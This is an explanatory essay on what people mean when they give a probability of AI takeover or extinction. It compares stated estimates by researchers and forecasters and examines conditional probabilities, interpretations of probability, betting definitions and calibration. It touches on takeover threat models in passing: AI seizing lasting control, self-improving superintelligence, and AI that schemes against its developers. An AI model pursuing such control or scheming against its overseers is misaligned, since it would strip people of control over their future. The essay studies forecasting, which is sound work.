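# Putting a probability on AI takeover: what a figure such as "about a half" can mean and what it tells others

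## What are people claiming when they put a number on AI takeover?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. This has never happened, and AI researchers disagree about how likely it is. Many researchers, company heads and forecasters still put a probability on it, or on a related catastrophe such as human extinction. Their figures run from below 1% to near certainty. The public mostly sees these figures without the question the speaker had in mind, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from speakers having different questions in mind.

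On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned in public that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, which has the fullest text of his remarks. He called the extinction risk from present chatbots low but worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which he expects to arise once AI systems improve themselves. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* cautioned that this was his personal estimate, not an official Anthropic figure.

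The BBC's *Newsnight* then put Hubinger's claim to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* quotes him as answering that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

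Two well-placed people mentioned 10% in the same week, but neither quite gave it as his own estimate. Hubinger gave a lower bound, which fits a belief of 11% or 80%. Hinton was judging someone else's figure. He ruled out 1% but didn't say whether 5% or 30% would have seemed equally reasonable.

Someone who puts a number on AI takeover is reporting a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.5, or 50%, means that the person finds the claim as likely to be true as false. The number they give, their *stated credence*, can differ from the one they hold, because people round, give bounds, or choose a figure for what it will convey. Hinton has said that he does the last of these. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades was 10% to 20%. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, the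 head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. A figure given for this reason is closer to a warning than to a measurement, but the warning would be dishonest if the speaker privately believed the chance was one in a million.

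### One label for many questions

The informal name for all these figures is *P(doom)*, from the notation in probability theory, where P(A) means the probability of A. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use the expression, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about careful reasoning. For years it was shorthand among the forum's members and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two pioneers of the field, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

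The term "p(doom)" has no agreed definition. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, asked people worried about AI to give it up, in part for this reason. He listed some of its possible meanings: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area), the same chance after someone builds superintelligence, and about ten more. Some people mean death by AI at any time in the indefinite future. Others include nuclear war and climate change, so a person with a high number may not be thinking mainly of AI. King argues that these probabilities can differ wildly, and that people who argue about them are often arguing about different questions, such as whether language models can become AGI at all,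 whether AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, and how hard it would be to align a superintelligence.

Reporters also treat the figures as estimates of the same thing. IBTimes used the phrase "different numbers on the same claim" for Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, the 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The figures look less alike when their terms are included. The table also covers Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and "15", the software engineer who founded 15.ai and posts on X under that name.

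| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition or effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15", September 2026 | under 1% | humans extinct because of AI | 2100 | expects people to keep finding ways to intervene |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | none stated |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none stated |
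| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | the coming decades | none stated |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, with or without deaths | none stated | people do their best to prevent it |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any route | within 10 years of powerful AI | people do their best to prevent it |
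| Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025 | near certainty, no percentage | everyone dies | none stated | someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |

Only Hubinger and Hinton (in September) were answering the same question, because the BBC put Hubinger's question to Hinton. Yudkowsky's position covers only what happens if someone builds the AI he warns about, so it is compatible with almost any overall chance of extinction. Amodei describes his event so loosely that a later observer could have trouble deciding whether it had happened.

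### What a bare number leaves out

Estimates of the risk from AI can refer to different events. In a takeover, people lose control but may live on, perhaps comfortably, whereas in extinction everyone dies. *Existential catastrophe*, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers extinction and most versions of takeover. It also covers futures in which people remain in charge and make a ruinous, permanent mistake. Surveys sometimes combine several of these events in one question.

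A reader of King's post illustrated the confusion in a comment. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose its power over the future. She is not especially worried that AI will kill anyone. Bob takes "doom" to mean death, gives 5%, and adds that AI is worth the risk. But he also puts the chance that humanity will lose its power at 95%, which he accepts for the sake of progress. Alice goes away believing that Bob is an optimist about human control. They agree about what will happen and disagree about whether it would be so bad, but neither is clear from their numbers. Another LessWrong post, *taboo p doom*, points out that two people may also share a P(doom) when one expects AI to take people apart for their atoms and the other expects a slow disempowerment in which no one dies. Preventing these outcomes would plausibly take different measures.

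The deadline can change a number just as much. Suppose, for simplicity, that each year carries a 1% risk of catastrophe if none has happened yet. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, within ten years and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, within a hundred. Someone with this belief can report either figure. Real beliefs rarely spread the risk so evenly. Someone who expects today's language models to stall, but their eventual successor to be very hard to control, will give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Newspapers sometimes change the terms when they report an estimate. Hubinger's "within the next decade" became "this decade" in the summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards".

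Then there is the question of whether the dangerous AI will exist at all. Here one needs the idea of a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Write B for "someone builds superhuman AI by 2050" and T for "AI built by then takes over". P(T | B) is the probability of takeover supposing that B is true, and the overall probability of takeover is

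P(T) = P(B) × P(T | B) + P(not B) × P(T | not B).

Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance that someone builds such AI by 2050, a 50% chance of takeover if that happens, and no chance of takeover if it doesn't. Then P(T) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If someone asks her for the probability of AI takeover, she can truthfully answer "30%", or "about a half" if she takes the question to be about how dangerous the technology is. If someone builds superhuman AI next year, before anyone knows how it will behave, her overall figure rises from 30% to 50% even though she has learned nothing new about how dangerous such AI is.

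People with quite different outlooks can reach the same figure by this arithmetic. A second researcher may be certain that superhuman AI will exist by 2050 and think it would then have a 30% chance of causing disaster. A third may think there is only a 30% chance that it will exist by then, but be certain of disaster if it does. All three report 30%. The second has most reason to work on making the AI safe, since he thinks it is coming anyway and can probably be managed, while the third has most reason to stop anyone from building it.

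Hubinger's figure is most naturally read as a total of this sort, because he named no condition. But he also indicated that the danger comes almost entirely from superintelligence rather than present systems. He didn't give a probability of superintelligence within the decade, but if he put it at 60%, an overall risk above 10% would imply a risk above about 17% once superintelligence exists.

The last omission concerns what people do about the danger. Forecasting takeover partly means forecasting laws, treaties, company decisions and research results. A speaker may include these in the number or set them aside to describe the problem that needs solving. The two resulting numbers will differ greatly for anyone who thinks precautions work. This omission is also the hardest of the four to state exactly, as Christiano found when he tried.

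### Christiano's separate answers

Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, had been giving probabilities in interviews. On the *Bankless* podcast, according to Futurism's *AI Caramba*, he put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at "something like" 10% to 20%. Listeners misunderstood his numbers, and in April 2023 he published an unusually careful list of answers to the different versions of the question.

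He put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 were for those systems staying under control but building smarter ones that take over. He also gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and deaths by other means, such as a more destructive kind of war or terrorism, accounted for the other 9. He gave a 46% probability that humanity somehow irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI. That total adds the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and people driving themselves crazy.

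On these figures, roughly half of the takeovers Christiano imagined would leave most people alive. (The match is inexact, since the 11% covers only deaths within ten years and the 22% has no stated deadline, though he told a reader that he expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall in the same ten years.) So Christiano could accurately answer "about a half", "about a fifth" or "about a tenth" when asked for the chance of disaster from AI. The 46% was the figure that spread, and when somebody later circulated it as the probability of AI killing everyone, he objected that this was "not really right". The nearest figure in his list is the 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, where "most" means only more than half.

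Christiano offered the numbers as best guesses to convey what he believed, and he did not claim to have a calibrated model behind them. He might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. He told readers to treat the figures as having 0.5 significant figures. One significant figure is enough to distinguish 20% from 30%, whereas half of one, if that has an exact meaning, is enough to distinguish 10% from 30% and not much more. He included the second digits in "22" and "46" so that the parts add up to the totals. It would be a mistake to look for a reason behind the difference between his 22% and another researcher's 25%. The order of his own figures is much more reliable than their size, because every takeover, as he defines it, also counts as an irreversibly damaged future, so a takeover cannot be more likely than such a future.

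Christiano's estimates assumed that people would do their best to prevent disaster. In the discussion below the post, he put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% in his list. He thought the figure might be 80% to 90% if the neglect went on indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first. He could therefore honestly say "about a half" and mean either the 50% or his earlier 46%, which is for a different event and assumes that people do try to prevent disaster.

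Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent supposition, because companies want products that behave, and it is hard to separate ordinary commercial care from safety work, or voluntary measures from regulation. The reader he was talking to had offered a figure above 95%, but on the condition that whatever people try proves insufficient. If the precautions are insufficient, disaster follows unless luck intervenes, so a figure near 100% reveals little about how hard the problem is. Although the two figures were based on different conditions, Christiano still thought the gap between his 50% and the reader's 95% reflected a real disagreement about the difficulty of the problem, and he may well have been right.

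### Proposals for better wording

King recommends dropping the label and describing the exact class of events when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for their P(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread from X in which he gives his reasons. He complains that others took up P(doom), which many people assume he invented, just as he had persuaded them to stop trading guesses about when AGI will arrive. He also objects that a useful figure would be "action-conditional", with a separate probability for each course that people might take, and that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures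 of how things work, as the three researchers at 30% do. He adds that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that even his own intuitions come only as rough log-odds. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%. It suits beliefs that one can place only to within a factor of several.)

One reader of that post asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since a treaty, a regulator's rule and a decision by the heads of the leading laboratories are very different things. Another pointed out that prevention is a matter of degree, and could not tell whether a policy had to bring the risk down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The second objection seems hard to answer. Yudkowsky's question reveals more of a person's reasoning than a percentage does, but two people cannot compare their answers until they agree on how much risk they would tolerate,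 and that tolerance is itself a probability.

The post also suggests, more modestly, that speakers should at least separate the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the chance of doom all things considered. The first figure is about how hard the technical problem is at the moment, and the second also depends on how competently humanity will behave. This suggestion is the post author's and not Yudkowsky's, although it resembles the condition in the thesis that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because they will have changed by the time it is possible. Much of the dispute is over whether the later techniques will be safe enough, so the commenter thought the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people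 to quote it as a forecast. The first objection applies only if the figure is used as a forecast, which is not its purpose. The second is harder to answer, given what happened to Christiano's 46%.

Another participant in that discussion, who thinks constantly about preventing takeover, saw nothing wrong with asking for the probability of takeover but found other probabilities more useful. These are conditional on facts about the AI, such as whether it schemes against its developers, and on the precautions in force, such as a cautious company having a three-year lead over its rivals. The resulting grid of probabilities helps someone choose what to work on, but is of little use to an interviewer who wants one figure. When an interviewer asked Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, for his figure, he declined to give it. He explained that he was not particularly confident in his number and thought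 that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff figures gives people a false idea of how much such figures matter.

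## Can an event that has never happened have a probability?

Nanda kept his figure to himself because he had little confidence in it. Other critics doubt that AI takeover has a probability at all. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish death records in 1662 that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records. AI takeover has never happened, so there are no comparable records to calculate from. Whether it can still have a probability depends on what a probability is, and philosophers disagree about that.

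### Four interpretations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three broad concepts of probability: a physical feature of the world, the support that evidence gives a claim, and a person's confidence. The physical concept has two main versions, frequency and propensity.

On the frequency interpretation, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of cases in which it happens, like Graunt's 36%. Humanity has only one history, so the proportion of takeovers in it will be 0 or 1. Richard von Mises, the best-known defender of this interpretation, accepted that it does not apply to single cases. He held that even the probability of one named person dying this year has no meaning, and that only a large group has a death rate. Other frequentists imagine the century running many times, so that the probability of takeover would be the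 share of runs in which it happens. But no one can observe these runs, and the share depends on what one holds fixed between them.

A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed interpreting probabilities as propensities, partly to make sense of single cases. A radium atom has some tendency to decay within a year even if it is the only one in the universe, and the present state of AI development might likewise have some tendency to end in takeover. That tendency is hard to measure, because physicists learn about one atom by watching many others of the same kind, and there are no such cases to watch for AI development. And if the present state of the world already settles what will happen, the propensity is already 0 or 1, and "about a half" is a wrong estimate of it.

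On the logical interpretation, which John Maynard Keynes set out in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. One-off events pose no special difficulty, since a detective can ask how strongly the clues implicate a suspect without having a series of similar murders. "About a half" would mean that the evidence supports takeover about as well as it supports the alternative. Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, objected that he could not perceive the relations Keynes described, and nobody since has found an agreed way to determine them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson, a recent defender of a similar idea, replies that it can be better to theorise with "a vague but powerful notion" than to wait for a procedure.

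In the last interpretation, a probability is a degree of belief, which is what *credence* meant in the discussion of Hubinger and Hinton. A person can have a degree of belief about anything, including something that has never happened. The drawback is that nobody can speak of *the* probability of takeover, only of a particular person's, such as Hinton's or Yudkowsky's.

Someone who reports a P(doom) of 50% is describing her own belief, but she normally also thinks that the evidence warrants a belief of roughly that strength. Other people can show that she has misread the evidence, just as they could if she had said "I think it will happen" without giving a number. Cosmos Institute takes every P(doom) to be a degree of belief, and it concludes too quickly that such a figure gives no information about the world beyond the speaker's state of mind.

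### Which past cases to count

A person who wants evidence for a probability will usually look for similar cases, and then has to decide which cases are similar. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. His chance of benefiting is 10% if he counts as an Englishman and 90% if he counts as a patient. This is the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability of a new one. Smith could look for figures on Englishmen with tuberculosis, but he also has a particular age and habits, and a class defined by everything about him would have only one member.

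Cosmos Institute suggests three possible reference classes for AI-caused extinction: new technologies going wrong, species-level catastrophes, and unprecedented changes in the nature of intelligence. The essay gives no figures, but Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession can supply rough ones. If an outcome has occurred in s of n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will occur in the next.

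- Count a hundred important technologies, from the plough to the jet engine. None has taken control of humanity, so the rule gives 1/102, or about 1%.
- A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years. That suggests a chance of about 0.01% that any given species dies out in a particular century.
- When *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, at least four other kinds of human were living in it: Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small island species. All four have gone, so the rule gives 5/6, or about 83%, for the less capable party in such a meeting.

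The highest of these figures is more than 8,000 times the lowest, and each has obvious faults. A plough cannot pursue a goal, and the mammals mostly faced changes of climate and habitat. Extinction is also a different event from takeover. Nobody is sure how far *Homo sapiens* caused the other disappearances, and the Neanderthals did not design their rivals or get to test them first. Weighing these faults requires a judgement about which similarities matter, and we cannot get that judgement from a frequency. Even within one class, the figure depends on what one counts, so someone who recognises only 25 important technologies gets nearly 4% instead of 1%.

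Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that it troubles every interpretation of probability. Propensities belong to kinds of set-up, and the present set-up could be described as "AI development", as "AI development by competing companies" or in many other ways. Logical probabilities vary with the evidence one includes. A person can have a degree of belief without choosing a reference class, but Hájek argued that a theory that accepts any consistent set of beliefs offers no advice about what to believe. If the theory adds that good degrees of belief should match frequencies, one has to decide which frequencies. He concluded that conditional probability is the basic notion, so a probability is always relative to some description or condition.

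*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that calling a probability a credence does not solve the problem, because one still has to know which objective considerations should constrain it. But if Hájek is right, John Smith's prospects in Madeira raise the same problem as AI takeover, and insurers still manage to set premiums for people like him. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* helps explain how. Statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer can try several classifications and keep the one that predicts deaths best. Nobody can do this with takeovers, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the lack of a suitable class as one reason not to use such numbers in policy.

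### "We simply do not know"

The economist Frank Knight had already distinguished these situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share of them will, so he can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight called this *risk*. He used *uncertainty* for cases such as the same man's decision whether to build a factory in a new market, where he has no set of similar decisions to count. Knight thought uncertainty explained why some businesses make profits and others fail. He accepted that the man forms an estimate, and may even have some sense of how far to trust it, but he did not consider the estimate a measurement.

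Keynes took a similar view in a 1937 article defending his economic theory. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability on matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention: "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as though they had weighed every prospect by its probability.

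Ramsey argued in 1926 that we can measure people's beliefs by how they act, and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage later took the same view. If people choose as though they had probabilities, we can work out those probabilities from their choices. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If her price is 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 40%.

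Ramsey saw that money is an awkward unit, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and he worked from preferences in general. Suppose that someone is indifferent between outcome A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it doesn't. If u(A) is how much she values A, and so on, her degree of belief in X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If she values B at 100, C at 0 and A at 40, her credence in X is again 40%. Ramsey also showed how to derive the values themselves from preferences rather than assume them. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities for which she chooses as though maximising her expected value. The proof applies whether or not the events have happened before.

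This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a credence in takeover is meaningless. It is a weaker reply to Knight, who could grant that the factory owner's choices correspond to a number and still call it a guess. The proof also assumes that a person can rank any two options, but somebody who buys at 30 cents and won't sell for less than 60 seems to have a range rather than a single number.

### Bets that lose for certain

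Ramsey and de Finetti did think that credences have to meet one standard. Suppose a woman gives 50% to AI takeover by 2100 and 60% to no takeover by then, and that someone reliable will pay out in either case. By de Finetti's definition, she will pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a takeover, and $60 for one that pays $100 if there isn't. If a dealer sells her both, she spends $110 and gets back $100 whatever happens.

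| | She pays | She receives if AI takes over | She receives if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on takeover | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket on no takeover | $60 | $0 | $100 |
| Both | $110 | $100 | $100 |

She loses $10 whatever happens. A set of bets with this property is called a *Dutch book*. If her two credences had been 50% and 30%, the dealer would have bought both tickets from her for $80 and collected $100. She is safe only if the two figures add up to 100%. More generally, anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. Credences that obey the rules are called *coherent*, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences are coherent.

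The bets in this argument mainly show that the woman is confused about what the tickets are worth. Together, the two tickets guarantee $100, but she values them at $110 because they were offered to her separately. People who never gamble sometimes find the argument unconvincing, and they are right that they could refuse the tickets, but refusing them would not correct the valuation.

Coherence allows almost any probability for takeover. A person who gives takeover 1% and no takeover 99% is coherent, and so is a person who reverses the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could coherently be certain that a particular sentence in its article rules the universe.

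New evidence may not bring such people together soon. The standard rule for learning, *conditioning*, is that after learning E, a person's new credence in X should equal her old credence in X given E. Suppose researchers make a discovery that both people consider ten times as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't. The person at 1% rises to about 9%, and the person at 99% rises to about 99.9%. Somebody at exactly 0%, the figure that Cosmos Institute reports for the investor Marc Andreessen, would not move at all. The essay calls 0% "a logical impossibility", which is not quite right, because a credence of 0% is coherent. But a person who holds it and follows the rule must ignore all later evidence of danger, so some philosophers require a credence above zero in anything possible.

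Ramsey, too, wanted more than coherence, and suggested judging the habits by which people form opinions. If someone expects yellow toadstools to be bad to eat, her best credence that the next one is bad is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are bad. This works well for toadstools, but a researcher worried about AI may have a habit of believing careful arguments, believing alarming ones, or extrapolating from trends, and each habit has its own record. The reference class problem therefore returns, because we have to choose which habit to judge the researcher's opinion by.

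### Betting on the end of the world

De Finetti's definition works badly when the event would stop the winner from being paid. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless because its owner could never collect. Someone 99% sure of extinction should therefore refuse to pay a cent for it, and the definition would give her a credence of zero. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives has the opposite problem. It pays in exactly the futures where savings would be useful, so a person who would otherwise save her money could sensibly pay nearly $100 for it, ignoring interest, even if she thought extinction more likely than not.

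The economist Bryan Caplan has a way round this. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes how the optimist pays the pessimist in advance, and the pessimist returns the money with a premium if the world survives. Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so a takeover that left people alive there would count as survival.

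We can't read Yudkowsky's credence directly off these terms, because his break-even probability depends on the interest rate. Let p be the probability that the world ends before repayment is due. Yudkowsky gains $100 now and expects to repay (1 − p) × $200, so without interest he breaks even at p = 50%, and the bet favors him only if he thinks the end is more likely than that. But $200 in 2030 is worth less to him than $200 in 2017. At a real interest rate of 3% over thirteen years, it is worth about $136, and he breaks even when 100 = (1 − p) × 136, so p is about 27%. At 5.5%, the $200 is worth almost exactly $100, and the break-even point falls to about zero. Caplan said he was mainly betting on real interest rates staying below 5.5%.

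Even the figure of 27% is too generous to the bet as a measuring device. In the comments the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030, and the bank would go unpaid in the same circumstances as Caplan. The bank loan is therefore better for him whatever he believes about AI. For Caplan, lending to Yudkowsky is better than saving at 3%, again whatever he believes, because he gets $200 rather than $147 in the only futures in which he can spend either. (This assumes that Yudkowsky pays. One commenter thought the chance that both sides would remember and bother to settle mattered more to the bet's value than anything about AI.)

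Yudkowsky said that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that he had asked for this bet as a humorous attempt to use Caplan's luck to the world's benefit.

Another commenter, entirelyuseless, reported a bet with more lopsided stakes. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, this suits Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. He could do so because he expects such an AI to destroy the world or because he doubts anyone will build one, so the bet doesn't isolate his view of the danger. Greg Colbourn later accepted $250 from Caplan in return for $500 in 2030. His loan doubles over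 fewer years than Yudkowsky's loan from Caplan, so he agreed to a higher rate of interest. That makes his bet somewhat stronger evidence of pessimism, though it still doesn't identify a number.

A bet is better evidence of what people believe when the loser will be able to pay and the winner will be able to spend the money. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Counting only dollars, MacAskill's side is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance above 20%. But the decision to bet also depends on how much the winnings would matter, and in an economy growing that fast the winners may already be rich and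 care less about the money.

A bet can also disturb what it is supposed to measure. Lina Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz point out in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that a person's credence in a claim can differ from her credence that the claim would be true if she bet on it. For example, someone who bets a fortune on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of the bet. If the head of an AI company bet his fortune against a takeover, he might become more careful. If a well-informed stranger offered him generous odds on that bet, the offer itself would be a reason to think a takeover more likely.

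Eriksson and Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), rejected defining credence through bets or preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but still finds some things more likely than others. He has nothing to bet for, so these definitions would imply that he has no credences, which seems false. Eriksson and Hájek suggested treating degree of belief as a basic concept, which betting behaviour can give evidence about but cannot define. This is a sensible way to treat P(doom). Yudkowsky can then have a credence in extinction that no wager would reveal, but listeners depend largely on his word for what it is.

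### People who help to decide the outcome

Some people who give probabilities of takeover also make decisions that affect whether it happens. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that *deliberation crowds out prediction*, meaning that a person cannot rationally assign probabilities to her own options while she is deciding between them.

Suppose the head of an AI company is deciding whether to release a powerful model. She puts the chance of takeover at 30% if she releases it and 5% if she doesn't. If she also gave a 60% probability to releasing it, then by de Finetti's definition she would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she does. But once she has the ticket, she can make $40 by releasing the model. The price she would pay depends on what she decides to do and how much she cares about $40, so it doesn't measure a forecast. If Levi is right, she has the two conditional figures but no overall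 probability of takeover until she decides.

Hájek replied in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that arguments like this show a fault in the betting definition, and that people can still have credences about their own choices. People often have a fair idea of what they will do while they are still thinking it over. If the company head has overcome similar doubts and released nine of her last ten models, it would be strange to require her to ignore that record. If she gives release a probability of 60%, and her figures are 30% with release and 5% without it, her overall figure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

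Hájek seems to have the better argument about what people can believe. But the 20% is still a poor figure for her to give the public, because it treats something she can decide on Monday as a fact about the future. The 30% and the 5% are more useful to anyone who might want to influence her, and they are "action-conditional" in the way Yudkowsky asked for. Levi's thesis has little bearing on Hinton, who doesn't decide what the companies release and can forecast their behaviour as he would anybody else's.

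### Alexander's defence and the missing track record

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has long argued that people may put probabilities on one-off events, and he collected his reasons in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). One reason is that words are too coarse. It is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second is much less likely. He also rejected the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He compared reporting that Yoshua Bengio gives 20% to an AI catastrophe with reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Both reports tell the listener what informed people concluded, and those who want the reasoning can read it.

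His main argument concerned Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose they put the impeachment of a president at 17%. Alexander pointed out that about 17% of the events that the team puts at 17% happen, that other good forecasters and prediction markets give similar numbers, and that the team's number changes sensibly with the news. He added that an oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better in the long run than one who used others. If somebody insisted that the number still wasn't a probability, he was willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 was 20%.

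One can reject this view without being a frequentist. The podcasters Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who answered Alexander point by point in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, said they were not defending frequentism as a philosophy. The most damaging objection, which Cosmos Institute develops at length, is that Samotsvety's 17% is a good number but a P(doom) is not the same sort of thing. A forecaster's calibration is a property of her whole practice of forecasting. She becomes calibrated by working on questions that resolve soon and resemble earlier ones, and by learning from the results where she went wrong. This does not show that she is good at questions about the end of humanity.

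Only part of Alexander's case holds up against his four marks of a good number. Nobody can check whether 20% of the things like AI extinction happen. Informed people don't converge on a figure either. Theirs range from below 1% to near certainty, though they are partly answering different questions, as the definitions behind those figures showed. A credence in takeover can still respond to news, and other people can judge whether it moves in a reasonable direction, if not by the right amount. Nobody has had a chance to observe whether people who act on it do better than people who ignore it.

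The essay also objects that no outcome could show a P(doom) of 30% to be wrong. That is true, but no single outcome could refute the 17% for impeachment either, since a 17% chance is compatible with both results. The difference is that people can check hundreds of Samotsvety's other forecasts. Alexander conceded that people hold probabilities about AI "more lightly" than those about Mars landings or impeachments, but maintained that a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. That is a reasonable defence of saying "20%" instead of "fairly unlikely", but it gives a listener no reason to trust the 20% as she would trust Samotsvety's 17%.

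## Does "about a half" mean 50 per cent or "I don't know"?

Alexander's defence of lightly held numbers assumes that a person who says "20%" means 20%. Psychologists have found that this kind of assumption is risky for 50%. When surveys in the 1990s asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer or from smoking, far too many answered 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to questions that made respondents come up with their own percentage. Some of them said 50 as short for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea. In the paper's two studies, the excess vanished when respondents chose from a scale that showed the possible answers.

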